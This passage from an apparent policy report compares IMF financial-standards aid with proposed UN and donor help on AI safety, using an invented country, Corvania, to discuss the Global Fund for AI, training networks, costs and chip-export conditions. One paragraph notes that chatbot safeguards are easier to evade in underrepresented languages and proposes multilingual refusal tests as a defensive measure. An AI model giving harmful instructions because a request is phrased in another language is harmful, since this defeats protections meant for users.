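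The West African union resembles the second case, and its IMF-trained central bankers chose the full version. But the IMF was also pressuring them, so their choice does not show that training had narrowed their thinking. Both explanations may be partly right, since a course can teach people to spot bad loans and also make them favor one remedy too strongly.

### Rules that exist only on paper

Some regulators adopt rules they do not intend to enforce. Jones calls this "mock compliance" and cites 2008 work by the political scientist Andrew Walter. Formal adoption is therefore weak evidence that a country wanted a standard.

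The book's main example is Angola, where banks often lent to political insiders without collateral, and insiders also received bank licences (Soares de Oliveira and Engebretsen, *Angola*). This helped the regime keep its supporters, so stricter supervision met strong opposition. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and the fall in oil prices from 2014, Angola's banks needed to protect their links with foreign finance. The country began to adopt international standards, but it left some out and did not enforce others, because the politics of lending had not changed.

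The earlier model can show why this is tempting. In that example, adopting the standard has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 10, and refusing it carries a penalty of 5. Passing the rule without enforcing it costs 1 and brings no benefit to the banking system, but it avoids the penalty as long as outsiders look only at the written rules.

| Choice | No aid | Aid of 5 for passing the rule | Aid of 5 usable only for enforcement |
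|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Adopt on paper only | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| Adopt and enforce | −4 | +1 | +1 |

Without aid, the country's best choice is to adopt the rule only on paper. Aid that arrives as soon as parliament passes the rule makes paper adoption even more attractive. Real adoption is the better choice only if the aid has no value to a country that does not enforce the rule. Help from an examiner who works alongside Corvania's inspectors on real loan files nearly meets this condition, but help from a consultant who drafts a law does not.

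Weak enforcement can also have innocent causes. The West African supervisors may have lacked the staff or independence to apply even the old rules, and Illy and Ouedraogo give no evidence that they adopted the new ones for show. One way to tell is to check whether enforcement improves across all banks when a supervisor gets more staff. If it does, the problem was probably capacity, but if inspectors still leave well-connected people alone, such as a bank chairman's son, it probably was not.

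## Help now offered to countries on AI

Help with financial standards came after the standards were set. Governments and UN bodies already offer or propose help with AI, though they have not agreed on a safety standard for that help to support. Most of this help would give countries access to AI or teach people to use it.

### What a country could adopt today

If Corvania wanted to adopt an AI safety standard in December 2026, it would have many texts to choose from. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of 40 experts, counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The panel found that most AI governance was voluntary and took place inside companies.

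Some texts on AI address governments. The European Union's AI Act is law in its member states, and Chatham House suggests that other countries could adopt similar rules. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. A summit that India hosted in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries. "Secure and trusted AI" is only one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth and science.

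Two other texts focus on safety and security. One is a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed it. The other is the Paris Call for AI Security, which has the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

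We found nobody who sends outside experts to grade countries against any of these texts, as FSAP assessors do with the Core Principles. The nearest thing to a grade is in UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which describes five tiers of countries, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 (countries that develop their own large models). The tiers are based mostly on computing power, data, skilled workers and the size of the digital economy. Descriptions of the higher tiers include legal safeguards, but a country with strict rules and little computing power would still rank low.

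At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would cover testing, safeguards, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation.

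The United States may stay out. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Costa Rica made a more modest suggestion, that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways of testing AI in many languages. Chatham House thinks such technical measures could go ahead even while the great powers disagree.

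Basel rules spread partly because large countries had agreed on them and smaller ones felt they were expected to join. Without a similar agreement on AI safety, Corvania probably loses little by adopting nothing. This could change. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. He presumably had AI companies in mind, but a similar rule for countries would work much like a foreign regulator's refusal to license a Corvanian bank.

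### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The proposal for a Global Fund for AI came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the UN. In September 2024 the body recommended a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The aim was for every region to have countries able to understand what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international work. As a secondary aim, the advisers hoped the fund would encourage common templates for governing AI.

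The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted the same month, asked Guterres to find voluntary ways to pay for such help. The UN page that tracks this request, *Objective 5.9*, marks its only milestone, submitting a report, as completed. Guterres submitted the report in July 2025.

His report proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a national AI strategy, some basic computing and a few pilot projects. The United Nations counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If they all shared the money equally, we calculate that each would get between $11 million and $33 million. FIRST committed less than $800,000 to its average country in eight years, but data centres and reliable electricity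 cost far more than advice from lawyers and retired bank examiners.

The fund would pay for what the report calls a minimum capacity in skills, computing, data and models, and for a national strategy and participation in international work. It would address safety mainly through the strategy and by teaching legislators and regulators enough to write sound laws and guidelines. The report does not divide the money between these uses. Many countries need a strategy, since 59 percent of UN members had none in 2024, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

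Recipients would have a formal say, because their representatives would sit on the proposed steering committee alongside donors and UN bodies, whereas the committee of the IMF's stability fund includes no recipients. Independent panels would judge proposals, all contributions and decisions would be public, and projects would be "needs-based and demand driven". FIRST's rules also required projects to be demand-driven, but its evaluators still worried about projects that donors had started.

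The report suggests several unusual ways to raise money. Large technology platforms could voluntarily give 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. Donors could also make binding pledges over many years and let the fund borrow against them, as the vaccine alliance Gavi has done.

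A third suggestion is for creditor countries to cancel debts if the debtor invests an equivalent amount in AI. If Corvania declined, it would owe what it owed before, so on Nozick's account this is an offer. But the report also proposes coordinated debt relief from several creditors, tied to AI commitments. If Corvania were in default and could already expect relief, adding an AI condition would put that relief at risk, which looks more like a threat. The milestones suggested for debt relief are outputs, such as a number of trained professionals or a national strategy by a set date, and a government could meet the latter with a strategy that nobody carries out.

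In February 2026 Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund. *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (UN News, 2026) reports that he called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit in November. We found no report of a pledge or payment, though we searched only news coverage. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it.

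The 2025 report also mentions a $60 billion fund that an African AI summit resolved to create, and warns that several recent announcements named no clear source of money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) seem to be further along. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that their joint initiative is starting in five countries. We did not establish how much of its funding, if any, will go to safety.

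### A network of centres, and China's part in it

Guterres's report also invited countries to set up training centres and link them in a UN-supported network. The network began in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), an article by Fudan University, one of the founding members. Institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union signed its cooperation framework at the launch ceremony.

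Less than two weeks later, Guterres said that over 20 countries had agreed to contribute (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). Some may have joined late, or he may have counted promises as well as members.

The network's members are existing national institutions that plan to develop courses together, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange research. The IMF's regional centres, by contrast, employ resident advisers who visit the same governments for years. We found no budget for the network, and it is unclear whether it could send anyone if Corvania's government wanted help drafting an AI law.

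Fudan's Global AI Innovation Governance Center, founded in July 2025, organised the network with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. According to the university, it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules. The centre has developed training on AI ethics, safety governance and international cooperation for officials, researchers and business people from developing countries. It has also taught courses on using AI, including one on industrial applications for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. The university does not say what the officials did after the training.

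China has a separate venture, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. We did not find out what aid its members can expect. Chatham House mentions it alongside Pax Silica, a US-led group, and says many countries face a hard choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download.

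Rival providers could make Corvania's choice freer, because an official who could take courses from China, Germany and the UN would hear more than one view. But if the free computing that came with a course ran only one country's models, Corvania might later find it expensive to switch to another's.

### Readiness assessments and training for officials

The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence keeps a list of the UN's training schemes. The one closest to an FSAP is UNESCO's AI Ethics Action Cohorts, a six-month programme for public officials from Africa and small island states. Participants work on a real problem in their own country, using UNESCO's readiness assessment and a tool for judging the ethical impact of AI.

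| | FSAP | UNESCO's cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The government, unless participation is compulsory | Public officials from the eligible countries |
| Benchmark | International financial standards | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| Who does the work | Outside experts, after a self-assessment | The officials, with expert mentors |
| When help comes | Mostly afterwards, on request | During the six months |

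The cohorts expose a country much less because no outside team grades it. Investors and foreign governments have little to react to, so ignoring the findings should have few consequences. But nobody independent checks the findings, and Corvania's own staff might have graded its law on insider lending more leniently than the FSAP assessors did.

This comparison covers only the cohorts. UNESCO's readiness assessment also exists outside them, and we did not establish how many countries have completed it, who paid or what help followed. UNDP has its own AI readiness assessment, so a small ministry could end up answering similar questions for two UN agencies. In the Pacific, Tonga, Samoa, Vanuatu and Fiji have had their digital readiness assessed.

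Much of the UN's other training is broader. The AI Skills Coalition, which the UN's telecommunications agency set up, teaches AI skills to business people, students and teachers as well as officials. UNESCO has trained judges and other court staff in over 165 countries on the responsible use of AI, including how to apply human rights standards to biased or opaque systems. A course for police and prosecutors teaches the use of facial recognition and other AI tools in investigations. Such a course may be useful, but it adds to the systems that someone in Corvania should supervise.

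A course from Germany's development agency deals more directly with rules. It teaches officials to design impact assessments, guidelines for government purchases of AI, and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out new products under supervision. The United Nations report states that over 87 percent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months" and cites this as proof that the course works. We doubt that it is, because no single official implements a national strategy, several graduates may come from the same government, and a government that sends people on such a course may already have been writing a strategy. The figure has the same weakness as the comparisons of aided and unaided countries in finance.

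### What each offer pays for

The table sorts the main offers by purpose. We did not examine the training and testing help that government AI institutes give, or whether any aid comes with Britain's proposed Manchester Compact on human control of AI, so the table may understate help with safety.

| Offer | Status in late 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Proposed, with no pledges found | Access and computing, then skills, with some help on strategies and laws |
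| Shared regional pools of AI chips | Proposed at the Bridgetown summit | Access and computing |
| UN-supported network of centres | Founded in July 2026 | General skills, with shared computing and data planned |
| AI Skills Coalition | Running | General skills |
| UNESCO training for courts | Running | General skills, with some work on applying human rights standards |
| UNESCO's cohorts | Running | Putting ethical rules into practice |
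| German course for policymakers | Running by 2025 | Putting rules into practice |
| Support for the UN's risk framework | Proposed along with the framework | Putting safety rules into practice |

The categories overlap, because a regulator needs computers and trained staff to test a model. Still, the Global Fund would pay mainly for access, and most of the existing help with rules consists of courses. We found no AI equivalent of the resident adviser who spends two years in a central bank helping inspectors with real loan files.

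There is a good case for more practical help. Global Issues reports Gill's warning that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. He said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat because rich countries have more systems to protect, but six teams cannot cover all the low-income countries.

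Language is another reason. In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), notes that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Suppose Corvania's benefits office buys a foreign chatbot that refuses to explain how to forge a medical certificate when asked in English. It might give the instructions when asked in Corvanian, and its developer abroad may never have checked. The panel suggests that countries write test questions with native speakers, which would take some skilled people but probably no data centre.

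India's summit produced a plan for a Trusted AI Commons, which would gather testing tools, benchmarks and good practice in one place. Companies that joined related commitments at the summit also promised better testing across languages. According to the South Centre brief, the scheme is voluntary and relies on the companies' own progress reports to check this promise.

### What recipient countries ask for

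The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), presented in Geneva in July, lists seven demands. The table pairs five of them with the nearest aim or offer from the UN and the organisations that might pay.

| South Centre's demand | Nearest aim or offer |
|---|---|
| Make technology transfer mandatory and pair it with technical assistance | Companies would volunteer computing credits or cheap services, in exchange for access to new markets and talent |
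| Give developing countries a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and tests | A minimum capacity in each country would let it join the discussions |
| Aim for rules that work together but are not identical, with room for local conditions | Guterres recognises that no single model can fit every country |
| Expand finance for AI infrastructure, including through the Global Fund | A target of $3 billion |
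| Treat national training data as a sovereign resource | National data strategies should encourage data to flow and respect the rights of its owners |

The two sides' stated positions are closest on money and local rules. They differ on technology transfer, where the South Centre wants an obligation and the UN proposes a voluntary exchange. In his 2025 report, Guterres openly makes a commercial case for AI aid, describing it as an investment in shared prosperity and expecting regions that gain access to become new markets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries, though he also thought it was in some ways outpacing safety. China's deputy representative at the UN in Geneva spoke of supplying "international public goods" to developing countries. These aims are compatible with helping the recipients, but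 a company that wants customers has more reason to pay for access than for a regulator who might say no to it.

Demand for help with safety is harder to judge. The South Centre calls AI "first and foremost a development issue", and only one of its seven demands mentions safety directly, though elsewhere in its statement it asks for institutions that can test and verify AI systems. The 2025 report found growing demand for help with national strategies, digital infrastructure and start-ups. A fund that paid for whatever governments requested might therefore spend heavily on computers and very little on testing.

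Some governments do want more control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks a country buying AI services should be able to cut them off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a leading AI company should pay if one of its systems hacked a Barbadian bank. Participants at the summit in Bridgetown called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in developing countries. But the hosts had chosen safety as the subject, so the summit probably attracted governments that already cared about safety.

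Governments as well as the South Centre have complained that developing countries are left out of standard-setting. At the Security Council in September, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, argued that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). Her country's central bank has recently aligned its rules with Basel III, which the country had no part in writing.

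There is still time to avoid this with AI. Kanni Wignaraja, UNDP's director for Asia and the Pacific, has urged Pacific countries to act now, while others are still writing the rules. Few of them have much practice at writing such rules. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

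## What a comparable offer for AI safety standards would contain

We found no AI equivalent of the IMF's stability fund, so the offer below is our own. We designed it for a country like Corvania, where no company develops advanced models but ministries, hospitals and banks buy AI from abroad. Corvania's benefits office already uses a foreign chatbot, and a foreign company wants to build a data centre next to the country's largest dam.

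### From the request to the later check

Corvania's digital ministry would first ask for a diagnosis. A lawyer, a specialist in testing models and someone who has run an incident response team would visit for two weeks. They could ask practical questions, though there is no agreed standard to grade Corvania against. Does anyone have a list of the AI systems the government uses? Has anyone tested them in Corvanian? Where would a hospital report a system that gave dangerous advice, and who could order it switched off? If governments agree on the risk framework that Guterres has called for, assessors could also check Corvania against its requirements.

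The team would then write a plan with at most three items, in order of priority, and name the office responsible for each. This limit would leave out some real problems, but a small office could not act on a long list, and the stability fund now limits most of its projects in a similar way.

The help would come next, and two years after it ended, people who had taken no part in it would check what had changed. They might pick ten recent AI contracts at random and ask whether anyone had read the test results before signing. The fund should set aside money for this check at the start, as FIRST's evaluators recommended.

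### What the help would deliver

| Help | What the experts would leave behind | What the later check would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | A short law that lets a named office demand information and suspend a system | The office has used these powers when it needed to |
| Purchasing rules | Standard clauses for government contracts | Ministries renegotiate or reject contracts that fall short |
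| Incident reporting | A form, clear definitions and a contact who answers at night | Hospitals and banks send reports, and somebody acts on them |
| Model testing | Trained staff and a set of test questions in Corvanian | Staff test systems before launch and after major updates |
| Data centre oversight | A licence and an inspection guide | Inspectors know who uses the chips and how well the operator guards them |
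| Shared regional experts | A small team that serves several countries | Countries other than the host use the team |

Purchasing rules would probably come first in Corvania, because the government could apply them to its own contracts without waiting for parliament. A clause could require suppliers to provide test results in Corvanian, report serious failures that occur in other countries and let the ministry cut off a system in an emergency. A large supplier might ignore such a clause from a country of four million people, but it would have more reason to accept the clause if ten neighbouring countries all used it.

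To test the benefits chatbot, the staff might write 200 requests that it ought to refuse, and native speakers could translate them into Corvanian. If the chatbot refuses 190 of them in English but only 140 in Corvanian, the ministry can tell the supplier to fix the problem before it renews the contract. Staff also need to read developers' own test reports critically, since a report may cover an older version of the model or only its performance in English. Corvania would still have to rely on specialists elsewhere to judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

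Data centres need a different kind of oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing any centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The operator would have to account for the chips it bought, protect its customers' models from theft, and report customers who trained the most advanced models or used them for high-risk purposes. The paper also suggests licensing the largest training projects and the firms that run them, but Corvania has neither.

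Sharing experts across a region would save money, but the record in finance is mixed. The consultants who evaluated SECO's aid calculated that a resident adviser at the IMF's West African centre could spend only about 60 days in each country, or 12 days on each of five subjects. They doubted that this could build lasting capacity. Until 2009, almost half the projects of the two African centres they studied took place in the host countries, Mali and Tanzania. An IMF programme in Central Asia also took a regional approach to common needs, but it worked badly enough that its evaluators recommended working country by country. We would therefore share only the testing specialists, because they are scarce and their methods carry over between countries, and we would cap the host country's share of their time. Lawyers and purchasing experts would work with one government at a time.

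### Who may apply, and who may advise

The office that will do the work should be the one to apply for assistance. This would let a hospital regulator apply even if its ministry has no interest in AI. The Central Asian programme appointed a senior national coordinator in each country, and this failed partly because the coordinators came from outside the agencies doing the work and had too little influence over them. A regulator may still ask for a rule that it has no power to make or no staff to enforce, so the finance ministry should countersign the application to confirm that it will pay for the staff.

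It is harder to decide whether to help only governments that seem committed. The SECO consultants wanted a "ruthless approach" to proposals whose results were unlikely to last. SECO liked the idea of scoring proposals in this way but lacked the staff. Strict selection would protect the budget but exclude some of the countries with the fewest skilled people, and officials can fake commitment in an application. We would offer a diagnosis to any eligible country and begin work on an item only when the responsible office had named the people who would carry it on. The fund should also record who first suggested each project, and publish how many applicants it rejected and how many governments declined its help, since FIRST's records left these questions open.

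Assessors who could later be paid to work on their own recommendations would have an interest in what they found. For this reason, the IMF barred the leaders of its assessments from working on the aid that followed. We would bar the whole team, because in a team of three everyone has a large influence on the findings. This would have a drawback, since the assessors already know the country and specialists in testing AI are probably scarce. But they could still advise other countries, and the fund could pay them to spend a week briefing their successors.

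The rule should also cover companies. A cloud provider that offered Corvania free computing and helped to diagnose its needs might well conclude that the country needed more computing, because the provider sells it. Dependence on such companies is a common complaint. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two civil society groups argue that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI so that countries are not locked in to one company's products.

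Open models would help in some cases, since Corvania could run one on its own computers and test it as often as it liked. But the ministry would then have to maintain the safeguards itself, and might have no supplier to call when something went wrong. The fund could leave the choice to Corvania by giving money and staff time, turning down computing credits that work with only one supplier, and teaching tests that run on any model. Its lawyers could also add a clause requiring suppliers to hand over the ministry's data in a usable form if the ministry left. These steps would make it easier to change suppliers, though Corvania would still depend on foreign companies for the models.

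### Who sees the findings

Publishing a diagnosis would let Corvanians see which systems their government had never tested, and would spare donors the difficulty FIRST had in seeing assessments. However, lenders, investors and foreign regulators would see it too, and they might make refusal more expensive. Publication could also help attackers by showing them which AI systems are badly protected.

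We would let the government own the findings and decide which donors could read them. The diagnosis would contain no grades, and the fund would not pass it to any institution that lends to Corvania or controls its access to chips. The drawback is that voters could not use the diagnosis to hold ministers to account unless the government released it. The United Nations report on the proposed Global Fund for AI recommends open data and independent evaluation of funded projects while they are running. The fund could do much of this without exposing a country's weaknesses by publishing what each project cost and delivered, and reporting the results of later checks by group of countries, not for each country.

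Confidentiality needs an exception for incidents. If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, other countries that use the same system should hear about it within days. Corvania could share the name of the system and what it did without revealing the rest of the diagnosis.

### How long the help lasts, and who stays to use it

Short projects are cheap and easy to stop, and AI changes so quickly that a detailed five-year plan would soon be out of date. But short projects may achieve little that lasts, as FIRST's evaluators feared, and other programmes have since moved towards longer commitments. SECO and the IMF extended each phase of the Central Asian programme from three years to five to make its results more likely to last. The US Treasury's *Current Project Footprint* (2026) lists a banking project in Albania that began in the 2023 fiscal year and should end in 2029, with advisers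 working intermittently.

Five years of regular visits seems about right to us, with a yearly review at which Corvania could change or end the plan. This would commit the fund to the country without tying either to a test that no longer suits current models. If the new office had almost no experienced staff, a resident adviser could stay for the first year.

Trained people may leave long before the five years are up. A bank examiner's skills are mostly useful to banks and their supervisors, whereas someone who can test AI models might find remote work with a foreign company. Suppose each trained tester has a 25 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that a given tester is still there after three years is 0.75³, or 42 percent. If the office trains four people, the chance that at least one remains is

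1 − (1 − 0.42)⁴ ≈ 0.89.

This assumes that they decide independently. In practice one good employer might hire all four, so training more people is only a partial answer.

The United Nations report suggests incentives for graduates to stay in their country, and ways for experts who have emigrated to contribute from abroad. The SECO consultants favoured training local consultants and helping institutions run their own courses. They gave Vietnam's projects a low score for lasting results, partly because many of them trained trainers or held workshops that were not directly linked to reforms in the institutions. Each person the fund trains should therefore have a real contract to review or a real system to test during the course. Some who leave the office will join Corvanian firms or hospitals, where their skills will still help the country, but the office would need to replace them.

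### Simpler rules and the right to refuse

A single detailed rulebook would make countries easier to compare and simplify suppliers' work. It would also make it harder for a minister to defend an empty rule as "adapted to local conditions". But a long rulebook can demand more enforcement than a supervisor can manage, as probably happened in the West African monetary union, and Corvania's first AI office might have six people.

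We propose that the fund pay for any rule that achieves a stated purpose. One purpose might be that someone independent of the supplier tests every system that helps decide who gets benefits, in each language applicants use. Corvania could meet it with a two-page purchasing rule, and a richer country with a licensing law. The fund should pay for designing the simpler rule, since otherwise a small country may copy the longer licensing law to save money. Incident reports, however, should use the same form everywhere, because nobody can add up the reports if every country defines a serious incident in its own way.

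Even if Corvania could choose a simpler rule, it would still have no say in the stated purposes. Seats on the steering committee of the proposed Global Fund for AI would not help, because that committee would distribute money, not write standards. To answer this objection, a donor could pay for Corvanian officials to attend the meetings where governments and experts draft the rules, and for staff at home to help them prepare. The officials could contribute the test results, since few developers are likely to know how their models behave in Corvanian. The drafters could still ignore the officials, so only voting seats at these meetings would fully meet the objection.

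The last choice is what happens if Corvania refuses a rule. There is good reason to tie money to results, because paying a country just to pass a law can encourage it to pass one it does not enforce. The United Nations report recommends considering grants that depend on results, and cites the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion this way since 2002. But if one refusal ended all the help, Corvania might accept a rule it did not want in order to keep its incident team.

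We would end only the help with the item Corvania refused. If it rejected licences for data centres, the lawyers working on them would leave, but the testing course would continue. The agreement should state that a refusal has no effect on loans, computing or other aid. The IMF has mostly behaved this way in practice, but a government deciding whether to refuse needs to know the consequences in advance.

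This also limits donors' ability to buy agreement. The fund would pay for experts, courses and test questions, but never for passing a particular law or signing a declaration. A minister who disliked a rule would gain little from a free manual on how to apply it. Payments could depend on results that don't require a particular rule, such as how many systems staff had tested. Donors would still influence Corvania by choosing what to offer, so the fund should let countries propose items not on its list.

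### What it would cost

If 60 countries each received three projects, one for each item in the plan, the 180 projects would cost about $33 million at FIRST's average of about $185,000 per project up to June 2010. That is 1.1 percent of the $3 billion that Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI.

That is too low for several reasons, beginning with inflation. The average American consumer price index for 2006, roughly the middle of FIRST's first eight years, was 201.6 according to the US Inflation Calculator's *Consumer Price Index and Annual Percent Changes from 1913 to 2008*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives 337.5 for October 2026. Prices have therefore risen by about 67 percent. (Using 2010 as the starting point would give 55 percent.)

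Resident advisers also cost more than short visits. The IMF's East and West African centres, which relied on such advisers, delivered about 123 projects for $38 million up to 2009, according to the SECO consultants. That is about $309,000 per project, or $517,000 in today's prices. This average is only a rough guide, because most of the projects concerned taxes, budgets and statistics.

We found no reliable figures for what AI specialists charge for this kind of work, so in the fourth row of the table we assume that pay makes up 80 percent of a project's cost, that half of this pay covers work AI specialists would do, and that they charge three times as much as other experts. This multiplies the total by 0.2 + 0.4 + (0.4 × 3), or 1.8. The last row adds a diagnosis and a later check for each country, each priced as a short FIRST project with the same adjustments for inflation and pay.

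| Assumption, added to those above it | Cost per project in the plan | Total for 60 countries | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST's average | $185,000 | $33 million | 1.1% |
| Prices of October 2026 | $310,000 | $56 million | 1.9% |
| Resident advisers | $517,000 | $93 million | 3.1% |
| AI specialists' pay | $931,000 | $168 million | 5.6% |
| A diagnosis and a later check | $931,000 | $234 million | 7.8% |

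The third row can be checked against the stability fund's costs. Judging from the IMF's accounts of the first phase, the fund's programmes with a resident adviser cost roughly $1 million per country. Sixty such programmes would cost about $75 million in today's prices, somewhat less than the $93 million in the table.

The assumption about experts' pay is the weakest. If every expert cost three times as much, the 180 projects alone would cost about $242 million. The table also leaves out the salaries of Corvania's own staff. Six people at $40,000 a year would cost $1.2 million over five years, or $72 million across 60 countries, and each government would have to keep paying its staff afterwards. The total would still be a small part of a $3 billion fund, but a much larger part of a fund that raised only $1 billion.

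### Where the comparison with banking fails

A bank supervisor can enter a bank in its own country, read the loan files, fine the owners and take away the licence. Corvania's AI office could do none of this to a developer in California or Hangzhou. Its position would be like that of a bank supervisor in a country where every bank was a branch of a foreign one. The office could test the developer's products, refuse to buy them and restrict their use at home, but it would depend on the developer's own government to examine how the company trains and secures its models.

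Central banks also had supervisors, budgets and some independence before the advisers arrived. A new AI office inside a ministry may have none of these, so similar aid would probably achieve less there. The Core Principles also change about once a decade, while a test for AI models may be obsolete within a year.

The benefits of AI safety standards may also go to different people. If Corvania curbs insider lending, its own depositors gain most. But if it stops someone from training a dangerous model in the data centre by the dam, most of the people it protects live elsewhere. In the earlier model, this would make B smaller and the aid needed larger. The invented values below show how much this could vary between items.

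| Measure | Benefit to Corvania (B) | Cost (C) | Benefit to other countries | Aid needed if there is no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Testing in Corvanian | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Data centre oversight | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Corvania would adopt the purchasing rules even without aid. Other countries would gain 10 from the data centre oversight, so they could pay Corvania the 5 it needs and still gain 5. This would be a fair trade, but the donors would be paying for their own safety. We think they should describe it that way and not count it as development aid.

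Expert advice alone might not be enough. Suppose that, of the total cost of 6, 2 is technical and 4 comes from the risk that the company builds its data centre in a neighbouring country with no licence. Advice is then worth at most 2, so B + s is only 3, which is less than the cost. Donors could add money, or the neighbours could adopt the licence together. Joint adoption might reduce the cost of the investment risk from 4 to 1 and the total cost to 3, so that Corvania, with the advice, would just break even. A regional agreement may therefore do more for data centre oversight than a larger team of lawyers.

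### Proposals that add rewards and penalties

Trager and colleagues would use trade to get countries to adopt AI standards. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Participating governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips, models and AI products to them. To remain certified, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own laws. Governments are often reluctant to punish a rule-breaker because each hopes others will do it. Under this scheme, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

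The proposed organisation would send experts to strengthen countries' regulators and, on request, monitor a country's AI companies for it. Its board would include countries without advanced AI industries. Trager and colleagues cite aviation, where the UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. After a 2016 audit found a safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, agency staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, three other countries donated courses, and Kyrgyzstan resolved the concern. But countries that fail such audits can lose access to foreign airports, so the case does not show what the help would have achieved alone.

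Penalties may be justified when one country's weak rules endanger others. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that treaties mostly failed to have their intended effects and that those with enforcement linked to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This fits Downs and colleagues' view that demanding agreements need enforcement. However, governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already expect to work.

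The import ban would matter little to Corvania, which trains no models of its own, but a refusal to sell it chips and models could do it serious harm. Corvania could turn down the organisation's advice and lose little more than the aid, but it would lose much more by turning down certification, so the scheme would fail the second of the four tests. The organisation would also be both adviser and judge. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification might cost less for countries that used the organisation's monitoring service, in which case it would partly be judging its own work.

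Later proposals focus on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a Secure Chips Agreement, inspired by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that would use access to advanced chips as both a reward and a penalty. It argues that states would have an incentive to take part "whether they initially agreed with it or not", which amounts to adoption under pressure. It also expects that large importers without effective rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent limits on their access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional safety treaty, cites the certification scheme.

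*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes making chip exports conditional on safety, with verification built into the chips, but it puts more emphasis on rewards. Development banks and other funders could subsidise the first use of such chips in health systems, farm advice and schools, where the benefits would be most visible. Corvania's hospitals might welcome the chips, but once they relied on them, the exporting country could threaten to withhold the next generation.

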